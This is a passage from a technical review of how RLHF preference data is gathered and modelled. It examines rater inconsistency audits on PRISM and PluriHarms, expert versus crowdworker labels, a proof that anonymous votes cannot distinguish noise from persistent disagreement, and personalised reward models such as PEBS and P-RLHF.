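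*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes to base a rater's reliability on consistency with their own answers instead of agreement with other raters. The developer would check whether the rater's choice stays the same at a later date, under a different wording, or with the two responses in the opposite order. The developer could then average these scores or take the lowest, and multiply the rater's part of the loss by the result. The careful rater who always prefers short answers would keep full weight, while someone who clicks at random would lose it. This method requires a longer record of each rater, because the developer has to ask the same person the same question more than once and keep the answers together.

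## Removing inconsistent raters: the PRISM and PluriHarms audit

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging raters by their consistency with themselves, and also looks for inconsistency in existing data. It argues that many labels don't record a preference. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave such different answers that they seemed to have no opinion on it. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. If raters give them too, no method of combining those labels will recover a preference, because the raters had none.

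### Searching for repeated questions

Raters in preference datasets rarely judge the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of these datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for accidental repeats. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful AI answer would be.

The search used a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning should get similar lists, and identical texts have a similarity of 1. The researchers took pairs of items rated by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. This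 was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the participant wrote "Hello" and the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that no plausible preference could produce such scores for a greeting.

The 50 may not be a judgement, though. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without showing them the number, and they report a spike of scores at 50, which the software recorded if the participant didn't move the slider. Several other examples of inconsistency in the audit also include a score of exactly 50. The scores may not have come from separate occasions, either. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two responses from the same model side by side, and a model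 can easily produce the same greeting twice. Someone who saw two identical answers might have rated one and ignored the other, although the scores of 10 and 100 are harder to explain this way.

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so most weren't repeats. Where the responses differed, the rater gave different scores to different answers, which is what PRISM asked people to do. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the identical pairs to 44 in which the same model had written both responses, and sorted these by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. Their sorting depended heavily on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so unsurprisingly they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

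The rate for PRISM also depends on how the pairs are assembled. In a robustness check at the same 0.9 cutoff, the researchers used 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% were inconsistent. The larger pool probably contains many different answers to the same prompt. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater contradicted themselves on 56.4% of similar pairs seems to be based on that pool.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in ways that should affect the score. In one of those four, one prompt is about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other is about gaining the trust of teenagers. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researcher also considered more harmful.

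The three equivalent pairs are a better test. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of observations, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and further apart in 16.7%. The wording may still have mattered, since raters scored one request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor 14.9 points higher on average than its supposed equivalent, which suggests that many of them saw a real difference. The audit therefore shows that people sometimes give very different scores to nearly the same thing, but its percentages are poor estimates of how often this happens.

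### More consistent raters were stricter

The main result uses another measure of inconsistency, one that doesn't need repeated items. Three language models assigned the PluriHarms prompts to themes such as privacy or self-harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater

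A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Most raters were below 1.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the filtered ratings would therefore learn a stricter standard of what counts as harmful, whereas removing harmless noise would have left the average roughly unchanged.

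Both headline figures overstate the effect of the filter. The 13 points are the gap between the average scores of the consistent and inconsistent halves. The overall average is midway between the two, so dropping the inconsistent half raises it by only about 6.6 points. The reversals come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The published figure appears to add these together, which gives 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters changed only 17, or 11.3%.

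Some of the 17 might have changed anyway, because with five raters per draw, a prompt near the threshold can get either verdict. The researchers report no comparison in which they removed a random half of the raters. PluriHarms also favors borderline prompts by design. Li and colleagues chose 64% of its prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, so the same filter would probably reverse fewer verdicts on ordinary data.

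More basically, the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose two raters each score five prompts about children, ranging from a harmless question to a plainly criminal request. One gives 5, 30, 50, 75 and 100. The other considers the whole subject dangerous and gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. If random sets of five scores have a variance of 900 for both, the first rater's ratio is about 1.5 and the second's is 0.07. The second rater, who is far stricter, counts as far more consistent, but the first may have read the prompts more closely. Raters who judge by topic would produce a correlation like the one in the audit even if none of them were unstable.

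A developer who filtered raters by the ratio would probably train a model to refuse more borderline requests, whatever the ratio measures. The data don't show that the stricter standard is better. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call the effect of doing so an open question. The effect might be smaller for preference labels than for harm scores, because a uniformly lenient rater can still pick the same response from a pair as a strict one.

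### Screening by trait

If developers could predict which raters will be inconsistent, they could screen them out before hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to do this for 97 PluriHarms raters, using traits including age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion, experience of online abuse and answers to psychological questionnaires. None of these predicted the inconsistency ratio at the usual level of statistical significance. The largest coefficient, for women, was 0.04 on a scale where 1 means random. Small effects remain possible, but none big enough to be useful for screening.

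The same traits do predict what people consider harmful. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, partly because most of the variation lies between prompts. Screening raters by these traits would still shift the harm scores without making them more consistent, which removes one reason to collect sensitive information about raters.

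The results are also evidence against giving each person a single consistency score. In the audit's statistical model, differences between raters account for about 11% of the remaining variation in inconsistency, and differences between harm themes account for about half. The same person can be consistent on one subject and inconsistent on another, so a low overall score may mostly reflect which prompts they got.

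### Is it only inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. They say inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which pure carelessness wouldn't explain.

This reply is only partly convincing. PluriHarms participants answered the two catch questions in a questionnaire before they rated the 150 prompts, so the answers can't show whether anyone was still concentrating by the end. The effect of carelessness can also vary with content, because skimming distorts ratings more on technical prompts. On the equivalent pairs about reactors and software security, 24.2% and 22.2% of the gaps exceeded 30 points, compared with 5.0% on a pair about executives at Goldman Sachs. But the Goldman Sachs prompts averaged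 6 out of 100, which left little room for scores to differ.

A retest gives some support to the idea that people are inconsistent even when they try. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first rated one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The researchers then tested models only on the stronger preferences. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests giving less weight to slight preferences before giving less weight to the raters who expressed them.

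### Replacing crowdworkers with experts

A developer might instead let experts set the standard, and Jha's *Whose Gold?* shows how much this can change the labels. The 9.2% rate of opposite winners in MultiPref covers the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, so no rule was needed to resolve split votes. Counting ties as verdicts, crowdworkers and experts differed on 23.6% of these pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, the benchmark's creators and outside experts differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

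The 9.2% is sensitive to method. Across all of MultiPref, it ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties within a group. It also needn't reflect a difference in expertise. Suppose 80% of crowdworkers and 80% of experts prefer the same response on every pair. Among pairs where two random crowdworkers agree with each other and two random experts do too, the groups will still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Better evidence of a real difference is that all three language models Jha used as judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This wouldn't happen if the groups were interchangeable.

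These differences largely cancel out in averages. Six models kept the same ranking whichever group's labels Jha used, although a ranking of ten equally spaced models would have an 86% chance of changing. Reward models learn from individual labels, so Jha expects the choice of group to matter more for them, but didn't test this.

### Expert checks and repeated questions

Companies also use experts to check raters. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this with repeating some questions, under a simple model of attention. A rater labels a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others. The chance of agreeing with an expert is then

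½ + cη/2

where c depends on how clear-cut the pairs are and how far the expert shares the rater's tastes. The chance of repeating one's own earlier label is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how much a careful rater wavers.

Suppose careful raters and experts each have a 70% chance of choosing the more popular response on every pair. Then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. With repeated questions and δ at 0.2, the two raters match their own earlier labels 90% and 82% of the time. This gap of 8 percentage points is five times the 1.6-point gap in expert agreement. Because the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, telling the two raters apart equally reliably would take about 25 times as many expert checks as repeated questions.

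The same difficulty appears in real data. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert would have to inspect about 100 to 500 labels per rater to reliably separate careful raters from careless ones. They point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

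Repeated questions are the better method whenever 1 − δ exceeds c. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that careful raters waver little, but the three-day retest suggests otherwise, since 68% agreement means that η(1 − δ) is only about 0.36. The raters could always be careful but often change their minds, or they could have fairly firm preferences (δ = 0.2) but be careful less than half the time, and the agreement rate can't show which. As with RE-PO, someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either can get a perfect score.

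Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough, but with 20 repeats, the standard error of an 82% agreement rate is nearly 9 points. A developer could therefore spot someone clicking at random but couldn't tell the two raters in the example apart. Raters who label only a few dozen pairs would have only two or three repeats.

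When a rater answers the same question twice in one session, the two answers need to be linked only briefly. Ghafouri and colleagues prefer separate sessions where possible, to keep people from remembering their first answer, but separate sessions require a persistent identifier for each rater.

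## What anonymous votes cannot show: a 2026 proof

Repeated questions can test a rater, but they can also show whether people disagree on a question because they waver or because they want different things. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous votes can't distinguish these two causes, however many a developer collects. A vote is anonymous here if nothing links it to any other vote by the same person. The proof doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for how people choose.

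### Three numbers behind a vote

The setup is one prompt with two responses, A and B. A preference for A counts as +1, a preference for B as −1 and anything else as 0, including a tie, a refusal or a feeling that the two can't be compared. Each rater has a lean *m*, the average answer they would give if they could face the question many times afresh. Someone who always prefers A has a lean of 1, and someone who picks A 75% of the time and B 25% has a lean of 0.5. Each rater also has some chance *a* of answering 0.

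Three numbers then describe the population:

- The average preference, μ, is the mean of m over all raters.
- The persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between raters.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is the mean of a.

τ measures persistent disagreement between raters, which is different from variation in the votes. If every rater sometimes picks A and sometimes B, with the same probabilities, the votes vary but τ is 0. τ reaches its maximum of 1 when half the raters always pick A and the other half always pick B.

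Many rating interfaces require raters to choose. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference then flips a fair coin. These coin flips favour neither side, so the expected share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, which contains neither τ nor α.

### Three populations with the same votes

Suppose the votes split 50/50, so μ is 0. Every rater may be guessing, picking A half the time and B the other half. The raters may instead form two equal camps with firm, opposite views. Or no rater may have a preference, and the interface has turned every 0 into a random vote for A or B.

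When raters are free to abstain, those with no preference do so, but a guesser still picks a side, perhaps because the answers are long and the guesser skims a different part each time.

| Population | Anonymous forced votes | Raters who contradict themselves when asked twice | Votes with an abstain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50/50 | 50% | 50/50, nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 50/50 | 0% | 50/50, nobody abstains |
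| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | 50% | Everyone abstains |

No statistical test on the anonymous votes can tell these populations apart. The votes follow the same distribution in both, so a test that outputs either "guessing" or "two camps" must output "two camps" equally often in both. If it does so 30% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time when people are guessing and 70% of the time when there are two camps. The two error rates add up to 100% for any test and any number of votes, so at least one is 50% or more. Votes on many different questions don't help either, as long as they remain unlinked.

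An uneven vote is ambiguous too. If 70% of votes go to A, μ is 0.4. Every rater might pick A 70% of the time, or 70% might always want A and 30% always want B, or 40% might prefer A while the other 60% don't care. Saravanan and colleagues show that the combinations that fit a given μ are exactly those with α up to 1 − |μ| and τ up to 1 − α − μ². When μ is 0.4, α can be as high as 0.6, and τ can be as high as 0.84 if α is 0.

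The right remedy depends on which population produced the votes. If people are guessing, the developer should average the noise away, which at 50/50 means treating the two responses as equally good. If there are two camps, any single choice will always disappoint half the users, which is a reason to personalise. If nobody has a preference, the forced votes don't reflect one, and the developer should ask again and let raters say so. RE-PO and RGPO assume that disagreement is error, and anonymous votes cannot show that assumption to be wrong.

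### Asking the same person twice

The remedy is to put the same question to some raters a second time. With votes coded as +1 and −1, the product of two votes is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the chance that they disagree is

(1 − average product)/2

Two different raters vote independently, and each vote averages μ. The average product is therefore μ², and the disagreement between different raters is

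D(different) = (1 − μ²)/2

Now take two votes by one rater with lean m. If the second vote doesn't depend on the first, their average product is m². Averaging this over all raters gives μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. So the disagreement of raters with themselves is

D(same) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting one from the other leaves

D(different) − D(same) = τ/2

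Suppose two different raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater contradicts their own earlier answer 10% of the time. The difference between these rates is 0.4 and persistent disagreement is 0.8, so most of the disagreement on this question would remain after averaging.

The formula also gives different values of τ for the two populations described earlier, even though raters agree on 73% of pairs in both. τ is 0 when the disagreement comes from independent errors, because raters then contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If the disagreement comes from firm tastes, nobody contradicts themselves and τ is 0.54.

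A single repeat still can't distinguish some populations, though. A persistent disagreement of 0.8 could mean that 80% of raters have firm views, evenly divided, while the other 20% choose at random. It could also mean that everyone belongs to one of two camps and picks their own side about 95% of the time. Both populations produce rates of 0.5 and 0.1, so telling them apart would require asking some people a third or fourth time.

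### What an abstain option adds

Repeating a question doesn't separate raters who are guessing from raters who have no preference, since both contradict themselves half the time. An abstain option does separate them. α is then the share of raters who abstain, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. But an abstain option doesn't separate guessers from camps with firm preferences, so a developer who wants α, μ and τ needs both repeats and an abstain option. MultiPref's raters could record a tie, but without repeats, their votes aren't enough to determine τ.

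Letting raters abstain matters even to a developer who only wants the average preference, because raters with no preference may not split evenly when forced to choose. Suppose half the raters are evenly divided between A and B, and the other half have no preference but pick the longer answer, A, 80% of the time when forced to choose. A gets 65% of the votes although the average preference is zero. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the bias in forced choices is unknown, anonymous votes don't even determine μ.

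A single abstain button still mixes different reasons for abstaining. "Both are equally good" and "I can't compare these" may call for different follow-up questions, and separate buttons would record which one a rater means. Raters also have to use the option sincerely. A rater paid by the task might press it to save time, and another might avoid it for fear of looking lazy.

### A link between two answers

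To measure persistent disagreement, a developer has to link two answers by the same person to the same question. The formula does not require that person's name, their answers to other questions or a reliability score. This privacy implication is an inference from the mathematics, not a result in the paper.

The developer could store even less than the two answers. D(same) depends only on whether they match, so the rating software could add one to a count of repeats, add one to a count of contradictions if the answers differ, and then delete the link between them. D(different) comes from ordinary anonymous votes. Even if the repeat comes days later, a temporary code for that one question would be enough to link the answers. Saravanan and colleagues describe the repeat as a "minimal annotator-linking intervention".

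But even when these counts show that a question divides its raters into camps, they cannot show which camp anyone belongs to or which raters are careless. To personalise, a developer must still learn something about each user.

Measuring τ for a single question also takes many people. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.1, 100 raters answering twice would give a standard error of about 0.06, even if μ were already known. To be 95% sure of choosing the right response to one question when τ and α each lie 0.2 from the cutoffs, the paper's guarantees require about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,000 anonymous votes and 240 votes with an abstain option. Fewer may be enough, but most preference data has only a few raters per question.

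Estimating an average over many questions requires far fewer ratings per question. The formula holds for each question separately, so it also holds for averages of the three quantities. Suppose 1,000 questions each have two raters, one of whom answers twice. If the rates are again 0.5 and 0.1, the standard error of the average τ is about 0.04. The developer would learn how much of the disagreement in the dataset persists, but not which questions cause it.

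### If people remember their first answer

The derivation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's lean. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose everyone guesses, but 40% of raters remember their first answer and repeat it. Raters then contradict themselves 30% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.4 when the true value is 0. If everyone remembered and repeated their first answer, a population of guessers would be indistinguishable from two camps with firm, opposing views.

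A longer gap reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which makes τ look smaller than it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a three-day gap, and even when raters had first called one response much better, their preference held only 73.9% of the time. That figure alone doesn't distinguish wavering from a real change of mind.

Saravanan and colleagues point out that two raters may keep disagreeing because they understood the instructions differently, not because their values differ. So although a high τ shows that more votes won't remove the disagreement, it doesn't establish that the developer should cater to both sides.

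Saravanan and colleagues generated all their data from the model in the proof, so the experiments don't test any of this on people. In the main simulation, they created 360 questions that each called for removing noise, personalising or asking again, with the same set of average preferences in each group. Only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three. The method using anonymous votes was bound to do no better than chance, because it always chose to remove noise, which was right for a third of the questions. The simulations confirm the algebra, but the proof doesn't depend on them. How independent people's second answers are remains an empirical question.

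### When a majority vote misses the average

The same ambiguity affects developers who want one model for everybody. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and ask how to train the model with the highest average reward across people. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards leaves that type's choices unchanged, so an aggregate is well defined only if such shifts can't alter its ranking of responses. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums, such as averages, meet this requirement, which rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off type.

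One of the paper's examples shows that most anonymous votes can go to the response with the lower average reward. Type A, 90% of the population, slightly prefers the second of two responses, with a reward of 1 for it and 0.5 for the first. Type B, the other 10%, finds the second response offensive, with a reward of −10 for it and 0.5 for the first. The average reward is 0.5 for the first response and −0.1 for the second, so the first is better. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the second gets 56% of the votes.

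A population in which everybody prefers the second response by 0.24 would produce the same 56%, but there the second response does have the higher average reward. An algorithm that receives only anonymous votes can't choose correctly in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without rater information, no algorithm is guaranteed to rank responses by average reward even slightly better than chance in every population.

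The 2026 paper also proves that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of people's reward gaps from anonymous votes. An M-estimator chooses its parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, as nearly all RLHF training methods do, and a consistent one gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the data grows. A model can still fit a spread of rewards to anonymous votes, but the result depends on the shape its designers assumed for that spread.

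As in the later proof, two linked labels from the same person are enough to get around the obstacle, but here the labels can be for different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such pairs to predict the chance that the person picks a given response in both. They then apply it to the case where both prompts are the same. This yields the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is τ/4 when nobody abstains, and a further approximation converts it into a variance of reward gaps. Raters don't have to answer anything twice, so memory isn't a problem, but the model has to extrapolate correctly from different prompts to identical ones.

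A corrected version of DPO uses the variance. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues didn't test this correction on a language model. Their experiment with Llama 3 8B used a different method, which requires a label from every type for every pair and learns only from pairs on which all types agree. It raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the raters were simulated, and the researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be hard to do with real people.

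### Choosing among three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes another approach, which needs no links. Each person makes a single choice among three responses instead of two.

In the proof, a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness, and the weights differ between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, the votes split 50/50 on every pair of responses. This holds whichever features the two halves care about, so choices between two responses can't reveal the distribution of tastes.

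Choices among three responses can reveal disagreement that two-way votes hide. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, with length scores of −1, 0 and 1. Half the raters give length a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. Every two-way vote is then tied, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. Under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model, where the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward, the divided raters pick the short and long responses 44% of the time each and the medium one 12% of the time. Raters who didn't care about length would pick each response a third of the time.

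A theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics generalizes this. If unlimited users each choose once among three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights, provided that the responses vary enough in their features and a person's tastes don't affect which responses they see. Many two-way choices by the same person would also reveal that person's weights, but the number required grows with the number of features, so a realistic reward model would need a very long record of each rater.

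Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people choosing phrases that fitted their personality. Two of the three personality types were exact opposites, and each person made only one choice. The method estimates the types and trains a separate model for each. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, and lowered it for the third type from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types and plenty of data reached between 71% and 77%, so the method was still far from learning tastes well, even though they could be identified in principle.

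A single three-way choice from each rater also can't show whether tastes last. If every rater liked long answers on some days and short ones on others, the choices would split into the same 44%, 12% and 44% as they would with two permanent camps. Telling these cases apart requires at least two answers from the same person.

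## Modelling each rater's scale and tastes: PEBS and personalised reward models

A developer who can link several answers by the same person can estimate that person's reliability, use of the rating scale, or tastes, each of which reveals more about the person than the one before.

Suppose a company keeps a reliability score, a scale estimate and a taste profile for one rater. The reliability score, like the one in RE-PO, might be 0.8. It predicts how often the rater will depart from the presumed right answer, but not what the rater likes. The scale estimate might show that the rater scores responses 15 points above average. The company can use it to predict the rater's score for a new response and, if the scores measure harm, to tell how strict the rater is. The taste profile might show that the rater likes short answers and dislikes religious language. The company can use it to predict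 which of two answers the rater will choose, even on subjects the rater has never judged.

### PEBS: generous and harsh raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models how each rater uses the scale. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj starts with an ordinary reward model r, trained on everyone's preferences, and leaves it unchanged. Each rater then gets a slope α and an offset β, which convert the model's reward into that rater's score from 0 to 100:

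score = α × r(response) + β + random error

The offset is the score a rater gives to a response with a reward of zero, and the slope is the number of points each extra unit of reward adds. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and −1. A rater with an offset of 60 and a slope of 8 would score them 68 and 52. A more generous rater who uses less of the scale, with an offset of 75 and a slope of 3, would score them 78 and 72.

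PEBS handles raters with few ratings by partial pooling, also called shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the population average:

final estimate = ω × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (population average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's own estimate. The method is "empirical" because it calculates τ² from the data instead of assuming a value.

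For the offset, V is about σ²/n, where n is the rater's number of ratings and σ is the typical size of the random error. On PRISM, Raj found a σ of 23.5 and a τ² of 115.7, which means raters' offsets typically differ from the average by about 11 points. Suppose two raters both seem to score 20 points above average, but one has given 5 ratings and the other 200.

| Ratings | V | ω | Offset above average after shrinkage |
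|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 0.51 | 10 points |
| 200 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 20 points |

With 5 ratings, the error in the rater's own average is about as large as the real differences between raters, so PEBS gives the rater's data and the population roughly equal weight. With 200 ratings, it gives almost all the weight to the rater's data. The PRISM raters supplied between 6 and 144 ratings each. The slope is estimated the same way, except that V also depends on how much the rewards of the rated responses vary.

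### An 8.58% smaller error

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Raj split each person's ratings into five parts, fitted the slope and offset on four and predicted the scores in the fifth, repeating this for each part. With one slope and offset for everybody, the root-mean-square prediction error was 25.52 points. PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is the reported 8.58% improvement. Individual fits without shrinkage reached 23.73, so most of the improvement came from treating raters separately and the rest from shrinkage.

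The gain is smaller on harder tests. It was 7.55% when the fit used each person's earlier ratings to predict later ones, and 5.88% when it predicted a whole conversation held out of the fit. The 5.88% figure is probably the best guide to the gain on a new conversation, since ratings within one conversation share a topic and a mood.

PEBS mostly learns how generous each rater is. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and the offsets still gave a gain when Raj scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. This limits its value for RLHF, where most training uses preference labels. An offset adds the same constant to all of a rater's rewards, so it cancels out when two responses are compared. A positive slope can make a rater's preference look stronger or weaker but can't reverse it. PEBS and the single shared calibration therefore picked the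 preferred response equally often, 68.34% of the time.

The slope can still improve the predicted probabilities. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%, though it hardly changed for the typical pair. Raj attributes this gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in that loss, so the gain must come from the slopes. On MultiPref's five-point comparisons, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%, whereas Raj's formula predicted 17.96%. Raj explains that such ratings violate the method's assumption of normally distributed scores.

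Raj reports a much larger benefit from a different procedure, which uses the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and then trains a new model with DPO. Accuracy on unseen raters rose by 8.8 percentage points with a Llama model and 12.9 with a Mistral model. But if the new labels record only which response won, the uncorrected rewards would have produced the same labels, and the developer could have achieved the same gain without any profiles.

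PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. When someone has few ratings and truly unusual standards, PEBS pulls its estimate for them towards an average that doesn't fit. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where such people matter. With around three ratings per person, PEBS did worse overall than a shared calibration, and it did better only from five.

### P-RLHF: a vector for each person

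Two raters with the same slope and offset may still have opposite preferences. To capture this, a reward model must be able to rank the same two responses differently for different raters.

An early method for language models, P-RLHF, comes from Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. Its "user model" is a table with one vector, a list of learned numbers, for each rater identifier. A rater's vector is the sum of a generic part, shared by everyone, and a personal part. The system places this vector in front of the text as if it were an extra word, and the reward model then scores the response with that word in view. Training adjusts the vectors and the reward model together:

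loss = a × (loss with the rater's vector) + (1 − a) × (loss with the generic vector)

The generic term keeps the model from fitting a few individuals too closely. The generic vector can be used for people who were not in the training data. The same approach works with DPO, where the vector steers the language model itself.

Li and colleagues trained on 23,292 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, all from the ten workers who had supplied the most, and gave the two terms equal weight. On new comparisons by those workers, their model was 61.72% accurate, compared with 60.27% for an ordinary reward model. With the personal term alone, accuracy fell to 58.59%.

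The improvement probably did not come from knowing the workers' tastes. On comparisons by other workers, for whom the model had only the generic vector, accuracy rose from 59.20% to 60.65%, the same 1.45-point gain as for the ten known workers. With DPO, the gain was slightly larger for the unseen workers. A method that had learned individual tastes should have helped the known workers more. Perhaps these ten had little to disagree about because they were judging summaries for the same employer.

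### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, like Chidambaram and colleagues, treat a reward as a weighted sum of features φ, with weights w that differ between people. The reward of response y for person h is

r(y) for h = w₁ × φ₁(y) + w₂ × φ₂(y) + …

Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth. Response A scores 0.9 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.8. A person with weights of 3 and 1 gives A a reward of 2.9 and B a reward of 1.7, and so prefers A 77% of the time. Someone with weights of 0 and 2 gives rewards of 0.4 and 1.6, and prefers A 23% of the time.

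Training learns the features and every rater's weights together, without anyone naming the features, by minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss on labels that carry a rater identifier. When a new user arrives, the system freezes the features and fits only the weights to that user's choices. This is logistic regression, which has a single best solution, and even a few examples help a lot because there are only a few dozen weights to fit. Barreto and colleagues point out that the fitting could happen locally. That would also let users keep their weights on their own devices, although the raters whose labels train the features would still need identifiers.

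They also prove a result about how to spend a labelling budget. With m raters who each give n labels, the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than roughly

√(2 × ln(2/δ) × (W/n + B) / m)

W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's labels, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. More labels per rater shrink W/n but do not reduce B, so even unlimited labels from a fixed group leave some error for people outside it. If W and B are equal, 10,000 labels from 1,000 raters give a bound about a third as large as 10,000 labels from 100 raters.

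The theorem concerns how well training results generalise to new people, and by its formula the best plan is one label per rater, which would also keep the record of each person as short as possible. But a model can generalise perfectly without having learned anyone's tastes, and a developer can infer almost nothing about a person's weights from a single choice. Learning personal weights takes many raters and at least several labels from each.

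Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters for their main experiments. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and made each rater either like or dislike each feature. The model received only the resulting choices. Given 10 choices from each of 500 new simulated users, it predicted their other choices about 70% of the time. The language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 examples in a prompt, did no better than chance.

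One comparison shows why identifiers mattered in training. The researchers took an ordinary reward model, trained on the same data without rater identifiers, and refitted its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original. A model trained on the average of many tastes apparently doesn't keep the features on which people differ.

The simulated raters suit the method, though, because each one adds up a fixed list of likes and dislikes and is always consistent. In a more realistic test, existing reward models served as the raters, and the method matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. The researchers had removed all the examples on which two or fewer of these raters disagreed with the majority, so disagreement was more common than in ordinary data.

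### Gains, data needs and side effects

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. One contains the Reddit comparisons of five human workers. The other two are synthetic. One of these has six users with deliberately opposed tastes, and the other uses eight reward models in place of people.

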